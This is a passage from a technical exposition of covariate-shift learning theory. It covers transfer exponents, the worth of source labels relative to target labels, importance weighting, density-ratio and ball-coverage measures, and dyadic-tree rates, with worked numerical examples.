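When this is below a small constant, every method gets many cubes wrong. The proof uses a version of Fano's inequality, by which no method can reliably tell which of many hypotheses is true if they produce nearly the same data. Among the 2^M patterns of high and low cubes, a standard result from coding theory gives at least 2^(M/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cubes. For any method, at least one of these patterns leads to an excess error of order r^β · M · w with probability at least 2%.

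For an evenly spread target, w is of order r^d, so setting the evidence to a constant gives the same equation for r as the upper bound. The margin condition allows the total mass M · w to be as large as r^(βm), and the excess error is then of order r^(β(m+1)). If the target need not be evenly spread, the construction can use nearly all r^(−d) cubes and put less mass in each, of order r^(d+βm). This makes the cubes harder to learn, which is why the larger d0 can't be avoided. In these constructions, source and target have the same dimension, but Kpotufe and Martinet adapt the proof to a d-dimensional target in a source of dimension d + γ and obtain the same bound.

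The lower-bound construction uses the same input distributions P and Q for every pattern and varies only the labels. The bound therefore holds even for a method that knows both distributions exactly. Unlimited unlabelled source and target inputs would provide only this knowledge, so **unlabelled data cannot improve the minimax rate**, although the field has put much work into adapting models with unlabelled target inputs.

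The bound leaves some room for methods that use unlabelled inputs. These inputs may improve the constants, and they can help identify which target inputs are worth labelling. The bound also assumes nothing about f beyond smoothness and margin. If the boundary between two classes tends to run through regions with few inputs, the inputs contain information about the labels, and a method that uses this information could do better than the bound. Covariate shift doesn't imply that the boundary runs there, so such a method needs an extra assumption.

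### A billion source labels for a thousand target labels

The balance between noise and bias is the same in regression. For an evenly spread target, the squared error shrinks like the effective sample size to the power −2β/(2β+d), with the same effective sample size as before. Take a Lipschitz function (β = 1), a source that fills a ten-dimensional cube and a target on a two-dimensional sheet inside it. Then γ = 8, and n_P source labels count as

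n_P^((2+2)/(2+2+8)) = n_P^(1/3)

target labels. With constants again set to 1, the exchange works out as follows:

| Source labels | Averaging radius r | Target labels they replace | Source labels per target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 0.32 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.18 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.10 | 10,000 | 100 million |

One target label is worth more source labels as the source sample grows. With more data, the method can average over smaller balls, which hold fewer source examples relative to target examples. Kpotufe and Martinet credit a reviewer of their paper with a geometric explanation. About n_P · r^(D−d) source examples lie within distance r of the target surface, and this number is the effective sample size. By this estimate, about 100 of a million source examples lie within 0.32 of the sheet, and the others contribute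 nothing.

Suppose a million source labels and 1,000 target labels give an effective sample size of 1,100. Another million source labels would increase the effective sample size by only 26, while another 1,000 target labels would increase it by 1,000.

The constants matter, however. With the values from the previous section (L = 1, noise variance 1/4, and a query at the centre of a cube of side 1), the error bound for a million source labels was 0.11. About 28 target labels spread over a sheet of area 1 give the same bound, whereas the table gives 100. With these values, matching 1,000 target labels would take about 45 billion source labels. The exponent 1/3 is reliable for this worst-case problem, but the figure of a billion source labels for a thousand target labels is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

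Clear-cut labels change the exchange considerably. Suppose that no target input has a label probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so that f is always more than τ = 0.4 away from 1/2. The classifier then needs to estimate f only to within τ, and there is no reason to keep shrinking the ball. For evenly spread targets, Kpotufe and Martinet show that the excess error falls exponentially, at most like

exp(−constant · max(n_P · τ^((2β+d+γ)/β), n_Q · τ^((2β+d)/β)))

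In the ten-against-two example the powers of τ are 12 and 4. One target label is worth about 1/τ^8 source labels, or roughly 1,500, and this ratio does not depend on the size of the source sample. Handwritten digits are probably closer to this case than to the worst-case regression function, since few of them are ambiguous.

### When 1% of the source lies on the target's surface

Now suppose that 1% of the source inputs come from the target distribution itself, while the other 99% still fill the ten-dimensional cube. Every ball then satisfies

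P(B(x,r)) ≥ 0.01 · Q(B(x,r))

and the transfer exponent drops from 8 to 0, with C = 0.01. Of a million source labels, the 10,000 or so on the sheet count fully, and the remaining 990,000 count for about 100, as before. Since the squared error shrinks like one over the square root of the effective sample size, it falls to about a tenth of its earlier value.

Total variation hardly registers the change, going from 1 to 0.99. The KL divergence falls from infinity to 4.6, the logarithm of 100.

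An exponent of 0 doesn't guarantee that the source is useful at a given sample size, because the constant C can be tiny. If one source input in a million lies on the sheet, γ is still 0, but a million source labels include only about one from the sheet. When a share s of the source lies on the sheet, that share contributes s · n_P effective labels, and the rest of the cube contributes n_P^(1/3). The sheet contributes more once n_P exceeds s^(−3/2), which is 1,000 for a share of 1% and a billion for a share of one in a million. Below that size, the error behaves as though γ were 8.

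The examples on the sheet must also cover all of it. If they come from only one half, γ stays at 8, because the definition depends on the worst target inputs. The squared error then becomes small on the covered half but doesn't change on the other, so the average falls by about half instead of falling to a tenth. For a large training collection, it therefore matters both how many examples resemble the target and whether they resemble all of it or just the most common part.

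### Target inputs that the source never reaches

When γ is infinite, the lower bound becomes (1 + n_Q)^(−(m+1)/d0), and source labels no longer affect the rate. The proof shows this without disjoint supports by setting the source density in the middle of the cubes to 1/n_P times the target density, so that the n_P source examples together carry about as much information as one target example.

One small uncovered region is enough to make γ infinite, which is a harsh verdict on a source that covers 98% of the target well. An appendix to the paper of Kpotufe and Martinet therefore treats the case where the definition holds with a finite γ except on a set of target inputs of probability ε. The bound on the excess error gets an extra term:

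constant · (n_P^(d0/(d0+γ/β)) + n_Q)^(−(m+1)/d0) + min(ε, constant · (1 + n_Q)^(−(m+1)/d0))

A classifier attains this by using one k in the covered region and another elsewhere. In the uncovered region it relies on target labels. If there are too few, it can be wrong on the whole region, which adds at most ε to its error.

In the ten-against-two example with m = 1, ε = 0.02 and the constants set to 1, a billion source labels and no target labels give a bound of 0.03 + 0.02. A trillion give 0.01 + 0.02, and no amount of source data brings the bound below 0.02. Target labels reduce the second term only when there are more than 2,500 of them.

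The extra term does not depend on how far the uncovered inputs are from the source, although the previous section showed that the unavoidable error grows with this distance. If f is Lipschitz with L = 1 and the uncovered inputs lie 0.01 away from well-covered source inputs, a large source sample determines f at the uncovered inputs to within about 0.01. This is accurate enough for most purposes, even though γ is infinite.

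The same appendix relaxes the covariate shift assumption by letting the source and target regression functions differ by at most ε at every input. The excess error then increases by at most a constant times (2ε)^(m+1). With ε = 0.05 and m = 1, this is 0.01 times the constant, so a small difference between the functions adds little error. But some inputs may have opposite labels in the source and target. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The two functions differ by almost 1 on such inputs, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything.

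## Density ratios, reweighting and average coverage of the target

The transfer exponent γ depends on the worst-covered target inputs, however few they are. Other measures of shift average over the target, so a small, badly covered region counts only in proportion to its size and difficulty. The oldest of these measures starts from the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of the source and target inputs. The standard remedy for covariate shift is also based on this ratio.

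### Weighting the source examples

The remedy is called importance weighting. Many methods choose the function g with the smallest average squared error on the training data. Importance weighting multiplies each source example's error by the density ratio at its input, so the method minimizes

(1/n_P) Σ_i w(X_i) · (Y_i − g(X_i))²

An input that is twice as common in the target as in the source has weight 2. Since p(x) · w(x) = q(x), the expected value of this sum for a fixed g is the target error of g.

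Shimodaira (2000) analysed such weights for parametric models. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result as showing that the weights matter when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true f.

For example, suppose we fit a straight line to f(x) = x². The source has density 3x² on [0, 1], so few source inputs lie near zero, and the target is uniform on [0, 1]. With unlimited source data, the unweighted fit is the line 4x/3 − 0.4, which fits well towards the right-hand end, where most source inputs lie, but has a mean squared error of 0.019 on the target. The weighted fit is x − 1/6, the best line for the target, with an error of 0.0056. If f were itself a straight line, both fits would converge to it.

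With limited data, large weights can make the fit unreliable. Here w(x) = 1/(3x²), so a source example at x = 1 has weight 1/3 and one at x = 0.01 has weight 3,333. Only one source input in a million falls below 0.01, but one that does can dominate the fit. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) points out simple cases where weighting fails, and proves guarantees for bounded weights and for unbounded weights whose square has a finite average over the source. In this example that average is infinite, so neither guarantee applies.

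*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's compromise, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the unweighted fit, and a power of 1 gives the fully weighted one. Powers in between leave some bias towards the source but make the fit less noisy than full weighting does.

### Why the weights cancel in a local average

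A weighted local average at x would be

f̂(x) = Σ w(X_i) · Y_i / Σ w(X_i)

with both sums over the k neighbours of x. If the density ratio changes little within the small ball that contains them, the weights are nearly equal and cancel.

Even where the ratio does change, weights cannot improve the error bound. The bias is a weighted average of the differences f(X_i) − f(x), and each of these is at most L · r^β when the neighbours lie within r of x, so the bias bound is the same for all weights. The noise variance becomes

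σ² · Σ w(X_i)² / (Σ w(X_i))²

which is never less than σ²/k and equals it only if all the weights are the same. The loss is usually small. If the largest weight in the ball is twice the smallest, the noise variance rises by at most an eighth.

A local average can approximate any function that satisfies the smoothness condition, so it is not misspecified in Shimodaira's sense. This is why the nearest-neighbour classifier of Kpotufe and Martinet could reach the minimax rate without weights. In a sparse region, a local average has too few examples, and giving them large weights does not add more.

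### When the density ratio is bounded

Although the weights are of little use to a local average, the size of the density ratio still shows how much the source data are worth. Suppose that w(x) never exceeds b. Then every ball satisfies P(B(x,r)) ≥ Q(B(x,r))/b, and the pooled sample has on average at least

(n_P/b + n_Q) · Q(B(x,r))

examples in it. A sample of n_P/b + n_Q target examples would put that many in the ball, so each source label is worth at least 1/b of a target label. For inputs in a d-dimensional cube, Pathak and colleagues obtain a squared error of order

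(σ² / (n_P/b + n_Q))^(2β/(2β+d))

and this is the best possible rate for the worst pair with ratio b. In such a pair, a share 1/b of the source comes from the target distribution and the rest falls far away from every target input, so only about n_P/b source examples are of any use.

For other pairs the n_P/b rule can be far too pessimistic, because b is a maximum. For example, a source might match the target except in one region that contains 0.1% of the target inputs but only 0.0001% of the source inputs. Then b = 1,000, and under the rule a million source labels are equivalent to only 1,000 target labels. Yet for the other 99.9% of target inputs, the source is as good as a target sample of the same size.

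### When kernel ridge regression needs weights

Kernel ridge regression fits one function to all the data at once, so examples from one region can affect the fit in another, and it is less obvious that weights are unnecessary. The method starts from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The kernel determines a class of functions and a norm ‖g‖, which is larger for rougher functions. The estimate is the g that minimizes

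(1/n) Σ_i (Y_i − g(X_i))² + λ‖g‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on roughness.

With a bounded ratio, the unweighted method is already close to optimal, as Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) show in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*. They decompose functions into a sequence of components, each with an eigenvalue that is small if the penalty makes the component expensive. If the j-th eigenvalue falls like 1/j², the squared error on the target is at most of order

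(σ² · b · log n / n)^(2/3)

and no method can improve on this for the worst pair by more than the logarithm. The effective sample size is again n/b. The user needs to know b but not the ratio itself, because b enters only through the best λ, which is proportional to b^(−1/3). A penalty that suits the source smooths too much where the target has most of its inputs and the source has few.

Under covariate shift, the penalty can't be replaced with a hard limit on the norm. Without shift, searching only among functions with ‖g‖ ≤ 1 works equally well if the true f is one of them. With shift, Ma and colleagues construct pairs of source and target distributions for which the error of this constrained fit is at least of order b³/n², which exceeds the minimax rate once b is larger than about n^(4/7). At b = n^(2/3), the constrained fit does not improve as n grows, while the penalized fit's error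 still falls like n^(−2/9), up to a logarithmic factor. In their simulations, with samples of 8,000 to 128,000, the norm of the well-tuned penalized estimate grew steadily with b to well above the norm of f. The hard limit excludes such estimates, even though a function rougher than f can be the better estimate on the target.

All this assumes that the kernel's function class contains f. Gogolashvili and colleagues drop this assumption and allow arbitrary weights. They prove that the estimate converges to the function in the class that best approximates f under the weighted source distribution. If the class contains f, the limit is f whatever the weights. Otherwise, for instance if f jumps and the class contains only smooth functions, the limit depends on the weights, and only the density ratio gives the best approximation under the target distribution. So flexible methods can need weights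 too, but they gain less from them the more functions they can approximate. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weights affected a deep network early in training but hardly mattered once the network had separated the classes.

### When the ratio is unbounded

If the ratio has no upper bound, its average may still be finite. Let

V² = E_P[w(X)²] = E_Q[w(X)]

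The second expression is the average of the density ratio over target inputs, so V² is never larger than b and can be much smaller. In the example where 0.1% of the target is poorly covered, b is 1,000 but V² is 2.

Ma and colleagues show that V² can replace b in the error rate, up to further logarithmic factors, if the kernel's components are bounded functions. Their proof for the unweighted method no longer works, so they weight the examples and cap each weight at √(nV²). The cap introduces a little bias but prevents single examples from dominating. For models with a finite number D of components, the error is of order V²D/n, whereas the earlier analysis of Cortes and colleagues gives only √(V²D/n), which is 0.1 when V²D/n is 0.01.

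The advantage of averaging is clearest with normal distributions. If the source has mean 0 and the target has mean 1, both with variance 1, then γ and b are both infinite, but V² is e, or about 2.7. If both means are 0 and the variances are 0.9 for the source and 1 for the target, the density ratio is again unbounded, but V² is 1.006, so by this measure the shift makes learning almost no harder.

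Weights may be unnecessary even in many of these cases. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, start from the identity

target error = E_P[w(X) · (f̂(X) − f(X))²]

If large values of w are exponentially rare in the source, then w stays below a constant times log n except on a set of inputs too rare to matter. The target error is therefore at most about log n times the source error, and an estimate that ignores the shift keeps its rate up to logarithmic factors. This condition holds, for example, when the source has density e^(−x) and the target has density x · e^(−x) on the positive numbers, so that w(x) = x.

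This argument fails for the two normal distributions with different means because the weights vary too much, but a refinement gives a factor of exp(c√(log n)), which grows more slowly than any power of n. Xu and colleagues apply the results to neural networks. In their simulations, the unweighted estimate was sometimes better than the weighted one, even when the weights came from the true density ratio.

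In practice the true density ratio is unknown, so anyone who wants to use weights must estimate them from unlabelled inputs. A common method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 0.9 probability of coming from the target, that input's estimated weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use a different method that allows unbounded ratios. They first estimate the ratio of the target density to a mixture of the target and source densities. If the target makes up half of the mixture, this ratio cannot exceed 2. They then truncate the estimate and convert it into an estimate of the target-to-source density ratio.

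Their guarantee requires many more unlabelled inputs than labels. In the least smooth case they cover, estimating the ratio is harder than the regression it is meant to help, because the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution must grow like the square of the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, that would mean roughly a million inputs from each.

### Averaging the coverage over the target

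V² doesn't settle the difficulty of a shift for local averages. In the example with source density 3x² and a uniform target, V² is the integral of 1/(3x²) from 0 to 1, which is infinite. But a local average at zero uses a ball of positive radius, and such a ball does contain some source inputs. Pathak and colleagues therefore use the source mass of balls in place of the source density. Their similarity measure is

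ρ_h = E_Q[ 1 / P(B(X,h)) ]

Larger values mean a harder shift, despite the name. If every ball of radius h around a target input contains 1% of the source probability, then ρ_h = 100.

The measure comes directly out of the error of the kernel estimate, which averages all labels within h of x and predicts zero if there are none. Take n source examples, and let N be the number that fall in the ball B(x,h). On average N equals n · P(B(x,h)). Three things contribute to the squared error at x:

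- If N is at least 1, the squared bias is at most L² · h^(2β).
- The noise variance is σ²/N. Since 1/N is at most 2/(N+1), and the average of 1/(N+1) is at most 1/(n · P(B(x,h))), the noise contributes at most 2σ²/(n · P(B(x,h))).
- The ball is empty with probability (1 − P(B(x,h)))^n, which is less than 1/(n · P(B(x,h))). The squared error is then f(x)², which is at most M² if |f| never exceeds M.

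Adding these and averaging over target inputs gives

E_Q[(f̂(X) − f(X))²] ≤ L² · h^(2β) + (2σ² + M²) · ρ_h / n

Up to constants, this is h^(2β) + ρ_h/n. The bound for a single point had the same two parts, but here the same bandwidth h is used for the whole target, and the second term averages the inverse of the number of nearby examples over the target.

Now suppose that ρ_h is at most a constant times h^(−α). The two terms are equal when h is of order n^(−1/(2β+α)), and the squared error is of order

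n^(−2β/(2β+α))

so α takes the place of the dimension in Stone's rate.

For a d-dimensional target with transfer exponent γ, α is at most γ + d. This holds because the definition of γ bounds 1/P(B(x,h)) by a constant times h^(−γ)/Q(B(x,h)), and the average of 1/Q(B(X,h)) over the target is at most the covering number at radius h/2. The average gives the rate that γ predicts when α = γ + d, and a faster rate when α is smaller.

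### Adding target labels, and the lower bound

With n_Q target labels as well, the noise term contains the average of 1/(n_P · P(B(X,h)) + n_Q · Q(B(X,h))). This is no larger than the corresponding average for either sample alone. For inputs on the interval [0, 1] and α ≥ 1, Pathak and colleagues obtain a squared error of order

(n_P^((2β+1)/(2β+α)) + n_Q)^(−2β/(2β+1))

when the noise variance is fixed. The bracket is again an effective sample size. With β = 1 and α = 2, a million source labels are worth about 32,000 target labels.

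For α below 1, source inputs are unusually common near the target inputs. The formula becomes

(n_P^(2β/(2β+α)) + n_Q)^(−1)

provided that the target consists of a limited number of separate points. As α approaches zero, the error approaches the rate 1/n of an ordinary average, because a fixed share of the source then lands almost exactly on those points.

No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor over the whole class of pairs with the same α. For α ≥ 1, the proof reuses the construction of Kpotufe and Martinet, with short intervals in place of cubes. All target inputs in this construction are equally badly covered, so averaging gains nothing, and the minimax rate for the class with exponent α is the same as for the class with transfer exponent γ = α − 1.

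In the published version of their paper, Pathak and colleagues say that in more than one dimension they can match the upper bound with a lower bound only when α exceeds the dimension. More importantly, the lower bound applies only to the hardest pair with a given α. They leave open whether a different method could converge faster than the kernel estimate for some other pair with the same α. The theory of sparse regions shows that this is possible when the bandwidth can vary from place to place.

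### Two predictions for the same shift

The pair with source density 3x² and a uniform target on [0, 1] shows how much the average can gain. As with the density |x|^γ earlier, zero is the worst point and γ is the power of x, here 2. With d = 1 and β = 1, the transfer exponent predicts a squared error of order

n^(−2/(2+1+2)) = n^(−2/5)

To find ρ_h, split the target at h. For x below h, the ball reaches the end of the interval and has source mass (x + h)³. For larger x, its mass is (x + h)³ − (x − h)³ = 6hx² + 2h³, except very close to 1, where the difference is negligible. Therefore

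ρ_h ≈ ∫₀^h dx/(x + h)³ + ∫_h^1 dx/(6hx² + 2h³) ≈ 0.38/h² + 0.15/h²

So ρ_h grows like h^(−2), which means α = 2, and the average predicts

n^(−2/(2+2)) = n^(−1/2)

At h = 0.1, 1/P(B(x,h)) is 1,000 at the worst point but averages only about 51 over the target. Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from the tenth of the target inputs below 0.1. Halving h multiplies the value at the worst point by eight but halves the share of target inputs with values nearly as large, so the average rises only fourfold.

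With a million source labels and all constants set to 1, n^(−2/5) is 0.004 and n^(−1/2) is 0.001. Cutting the error to a tenth requires 316 times as much data at the first rate and 100 times as much at the second. Both are valid upper bounds for the same method on the same pair, but the slower one is loose. The gain is the same for any source density proportional to x^κ with κ above 1. The transfer exponent is κ, so the bound based on the worst point has κ + 1 in place of the dimension, whereas α is κ.

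Neither V² nor ρ_h is better in every case:

| Source | Target | Largest ratio b | V² | γ | Growth of ρ_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Uniform on [0, 0.01] | 100 | 100 | 0 | h^(−1) |
| Density 3x² on [0, 1] | Uniform on [0, 1] | infinite | infinite | 2 | h^(−2) |
| Uniform on a 3-dimensional cube | Uniform on a flat slice of it | no ratio | no ratio | 1 | h^(−3) |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | Normal, mean 1, variance 1 | infinite | 2.7 | infinite | infinite for h below 1 |

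For the slice, ρ_h can be used even though the density ratio doesn't exist, but it gives the same rate as γ because all points of the slice are about equally well covered. For the normal distributions, 1/P(B(x,h)) grows faster in the tail than the target density falls, so its average over the target is infinite and the bound fails. The actual error of the kernel estimate stays finite, because for a bounded f the worst the estimate can do is predict zero or average a few noisy labels.

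### Target inputs outside the source's support

Averaging does not help if part of the target lies outside the source's support. Small balls around those inputs have no source mass, so ρ_h is infinite for small h even if only 1% of the target is affected. In regression, some error at those inputs is unavoidable, by the bump argument. But classification only requires knowing whether f(x) is above or below 1/2, and source labels some distance away can be enough for that.

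Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift*, turn this observation into a measure. They define the vicinity of x as x itself together with all points x′ for which

2L · ‖x − x′‖^β < |f(x) − 1/2|

By the smoothness condition, f(x′) differs from f(x) by less than half of the distance between f(x) and 1/2. The best prediction is therefore the same throughout the vicinity, and f stays clear of 1/2 by at least half of that distance. The measure replaces the coverage of x by that of the best-covered point in its vicinity:

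E_Q[ min over x′ in the vicinity of X of 1/P(B(x′,r)) ]

If this grows at most like r^(−a) as r shrinks, and there are only source labels, the excess error is at most of order

n_P^(−(1+m)/(2+m+max(1, a/β)))

with an extra logarithm when a = β. Here m is the margin exponent. The classifier is the ordinary k-nearest-neighbour rule with a suitable k. Since x belongs to its own vicinity, the exponent a is never larger than the α of ρ_h, so the bound is at least as good as the one from ρ_h for every pair.

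Their example has a source uniform on [−7/8, 7/8], a target uniform on [−1, 1], and f(x) = (1 + x)/2. An eighth of the target inputs lie outside the source's support, and both γ and α are infinite. But f(1) = 1, which is as far from 1/2 as possible, and the vicinity of x = 1 extends down to x = 1/2, well inside the source's support. The other uncovered inputs are similar, so a = 1. With β = 1 and m = 1, the excess error falls like n_P^(−1/2), up to a logarithm, without any target labels. The appendix of Kpotufe and Martinet, which allows for an uncovered set of probability ε, would leave a term of 1/8 that never shrinks.

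The result holds only if the label is clear at the uncovered inputs and the source is close to them. Because |f(x) − 1/2| is at most 1/2, the vicinity for β = 1 has a radius of at most 1/(4L). Fujikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be uninformative when the supports are far apart, and they prove no lower bound. The condition depends on f at inputs without source labels, so a user cannot verify it from the source data without assuming a value for L.

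Their experiment provides only limited evidence that learning is possible outside the source's support. They trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on between 256 and 262,144 source examples and 10 target examples. The excess error fell at the predicted rate when k was chosen by their formula, but did not fall when k was chosen according to ρ_h. However, less than 1% of the target lay outside the source's support. An infinite α also means that the recommended k doesn't grow with n_P, and the formula then gives a k of only 5 or 6. A classifier that averages 5 or 6 noisy labels stops improving on any data, whether or not the source covers it. The comparison therefore mainly shows that an overly pessimistic measure leads to a bad choice of k.

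The practical motivation is Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and photographs. Methods trained on one style have some success on another, although the images look so different that the supports probably do not overlap. The vicinity argument could explain this success if a clip-art bicycle were close enough to a photographed one, relative to how fast the label probabilities change. Nobody has shown that this holds for distances between pixel values, and it seems unlikely, since pictures of the same object in two styles can differ at nearly every pixel.

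## Partition trees and the relative dimension of two distributions

A decision tree makes one prediction per cell, so its average error on the target is a sum with one term per cell. Under covariate shift, the part of this error that comes from noisy labels grows as the cells shrink, at a speed that depends on both the source and target distributions. This speed replaces the dimension in the error rate.

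### A vote in each cube

Galbraith and Kpotufe study dyadic trees, which start from a cube of side 1 and halve every side at each level. In D dimensions each cube splits into 2^D smaller ones, and after i levels the cubes have side r = 2^(−i). Each final cube is given the most common label among the examples in it. The depth of the tree sets the size of the neighbourhood, as k does for nearest neighbours.

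In high dimensions, a dyadic tree has few useful levels. If a million examples fill a ten-dimensional unit cube evenly, each cube of side 1/2 contains about 977 of them and each cube of side 1/4 only about one. Having few levels affects the constant in the error bound but not the exponent. Without shift, dyadic trees reach minimax rates. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) cites two such results, one by Binev and colleagues (2014) for a broad family of smooth functions and one by Scott and Nowak (2006) under an assumption about how many small boxes the decision boundary passes through.

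Because the positions of the cubes don't depend on the data, a cube may barely overlap the region where the inputs lie. Suppose the target is uniform on [0, 0.5001], and the source has a density proportional to (0.5001 − x)² on the same interval. The cell from 0.5 to 0.75 then contains 0.02% of the target inputs but only about eight in a trillion of the source inputs. It will almost never contain a source example, although many lie a short distance to the left.

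Galbraith and Kpotufe avoid this problem by taking the vote in an enlarged cube of side 3r, which always includes every source example within r of x in each coordinate. Here the enlarged cube runs from 0.25 to 1 and contains an eighth of the source.

### The sum that sets the noise

A cell A contains about n_P · P(A) source examples, so the noise variance of the average label in A is about σ²/(n_P · P(A)). Since a share Q(A) of the target inputs falls in A, the noise averaged over the target is about

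(σ²/n_P) · Σ_A Q(A)/P(A)

where the sum runs over all cells with target mass. Call the sum S(r). Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly point out in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) that it equals the target average of 1/P(A(X)) for any partition, where A(X) is the cell containing X. The measure ρ_h is its kernel counterpart, with balls in place of cells.

The source density 3x² with a uniform target on [0, 1] again makes a convenient example:

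| Side r | Source mass of the leftmost cell | S(r) | S(r) without shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1/64 | 19.6 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 1/512 | 80.9 | 8 |

Halving the side length of the cells doubles the sum without shift and roughly quadruples it with the shift. Under the shift, most of the sum comes from the leftmost cell, which contributes 16 of the 19.6 when the side length is 1/4.

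The aggregate transfer exponent g is the smallest exponent for which

S(r) ≤ C · r^(−g)

holds for some constant C and every r. In the example g = 2. Galbraith and Kpotufe require the bound for every grid of cells of roughly equal size, so that g doesn't depend on where the cuts happen to fall. Each cell has to contain the ball of radius r around some point and lie inside the ball of radius 2r around it.

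### The oracle rate

In classification, noise matters only when it changes the outcome of a vote. Suppose f(x) is at distance t from 1/2, and t is at least twice the largest bias possible in the cell, which is of order r^β. The expected share of 1s in the cell is then on the correct side of 1/2 by at least t/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent labels strays from its mean, N labels give the wrong majority with probability at most exp(−N t²/2). With N near n_P · P(A), this is at most a constant times

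1/(n_P · P(A) · t²)

If the probability of label 1 at x differs from 1/2 by t, a wrong vote there adds 2t to the excess error. Summed over all cells, the inputs where this difference is about t therefore contribute at most a constant times S(r)/(n_P · t). This bound is largest for the smallest t, which is of order r^β.

Closer to 1/2, the bias alone can flip the vote. As with nearest neighbours, the margin condition limits the cost of this, here to order r^(β(m+1)). Altogether,

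excess error ≤ constant · ( r^(β(m+1)) + r^(−β) · S(r)/n_P )

If S(r) is of order r^(−g), the two terms are equal when r^(2β+βm+g) = 1/n_P. The same calculation with target labels has d in place of g, because without shift S(r) just counts the cells that the target occupies. Using whichever sample is better, the tree reaches an excess error of the order of the smaller of

n_P^(−β(m+1)/(2β+βm+g)) and n_Q^(−β(m+1)/(2β+βm+d))

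This is an oracle rate, which assumes that we choose the best level r knowing g, d, β and m. Galbraith and Kpotufe also give a pruning algorithm, described in a later section, that chooses the level from the data. They also prove a lower bound, so no other method can improve on the rate for all pairs with the same exponents.

The second expression has the target dimension d where the first has g, so learning from n_P source labels is as hard as learning from n_P labels without shift in a g-dimensional problem. This is why Galbraith and Kpotufe call g a relative dimension of the two distributions.

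### Minkowski and Rényi dimension

If g is a relative dimension, then g of Q against itself ought to be an ordinary dimension of Q. It is the Minkowski dimension, and the proof is short. When P = Q, every term of the sum is Q(A)/Q(A) = 1, so S(r) is the number of cells that contain target mass. This number is close to the covering number N(r) of the target inputs:

- Each cube of side r fits inside a ball of radius √D · r around any of its points. Balls of this size around one point of each occupied cube cover the target inputs, so N(√D · r) ≤ S(r).
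- A ball of radius r is 2r wide along each coordinate, so it meets at most three rows of cubes in each direction and at most 3^D cubes in all. Hence S(r) ≤ 3^D · N(r).

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1/r) makes the constants disappear as r goes to zero, which leaves the Minkowski dimension.

The count takes no notice of how much mass a cell contains. A cell with a millionth of the target mass matters little to the average error, but it also receives only a millionth of the training examples, and the two effects cancel. Rényi dimensions do take the mass into account. The Rényi dimension of order a, for a other than 1, is the limit of

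(1/(1−a)) · log( Σ_A Q(A)^a ) / log(1/r)

At order 0, every occupied cell counts as 1, which gives the Minkowski dimension again. At higher orders, the cells with the most probability mass dominate. If 99% of the target distribution lies on a curve and the other 1% is spread over a square, the dimension is 2 at order 0 and 1 at order 2.

Replacing Q(A)^a with Q(A) · P(A)^(a−1) extends the Rényi dimension to two distributions. The formula is unchanged when P = Q, and at order 0 the sum becomes Σ Q(A)/P(A). The aggregate transfer exponent is therefore a Rényi dimension of order 0 relative to the source P.

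### How small and how large g can be

Can a source be better than the target itself? For an evenly spread target, the exponent cannot improve. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ_A √Q(A))² ≤ Σ_A Q(A)/P(A) · Σ_A P(A) ≤ S(r)

Suppose no cell of side r has target mass above a constant times r^d, which holds, for example, when the target has a bounded density on a d-dimensional surface. Then √Q(A) is at least Q(A) divided by a constant times r^(d/2), and since the target masses add up to 1, the left-hand side is at least of order r^(−d). So g ≥ d, which means that source labels alone never give a better exponent than the same number of target labels, and the benefit of a source comes from how many labels it has.

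The condition matters because, when the target is uneven, training data from a different uneven source can be more useful than data from the target itself. Suppose the target inputs are the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the j-th point has probability 2^(−j). The Minkowski dimension of this set is 1/2, so S(r) grows like r^(−1/2) when the training data come from the target. A source that gives the j-th point a probability proportional to 2^(−j/2) samples the rare points more often. Its S(r) never exceeds 5.9, so g = 0. For any source, g is at least the growth exponent of the left-hand side of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is the Rényi dimension of the target at order 1/2.

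In the other direction, g is at most γ + d if the covering number of the target is at most of order r^(−d). This is easiest to show for the enlarged cubes. Measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, and let x be a target input in cell A. The enlarged cube contains the ball B(x,r), and this ball contains A, so by the definition of the transfer exponent

P(enlarged cube) ≥ P(B(x,r)) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(B(x,r)) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(A)

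Each term of the sum is therefore at most of order r^(−γ), and there are at most order r^(−d) terms. The argument also works for the cells of an ordinary grid if the source is a doubling measure, meaning that halving the radius of a ball leaves at least a fixed positive fraction of its mass.

The bound g ≤ γ + d is an equality when the source covers every target cell equally badly. Suppose the target inputs are spread evenly over a two-dimensional sheet inside a ten-dimensional cube that the source inputs fill evenly. The sheet meets about r^(−2) cells of width r, and in each the ratio of target to source probability is about r²/r^10 = r^(−8). These ratios sum to about r^(−10), so g = 10, γ = 8 and d = 2.

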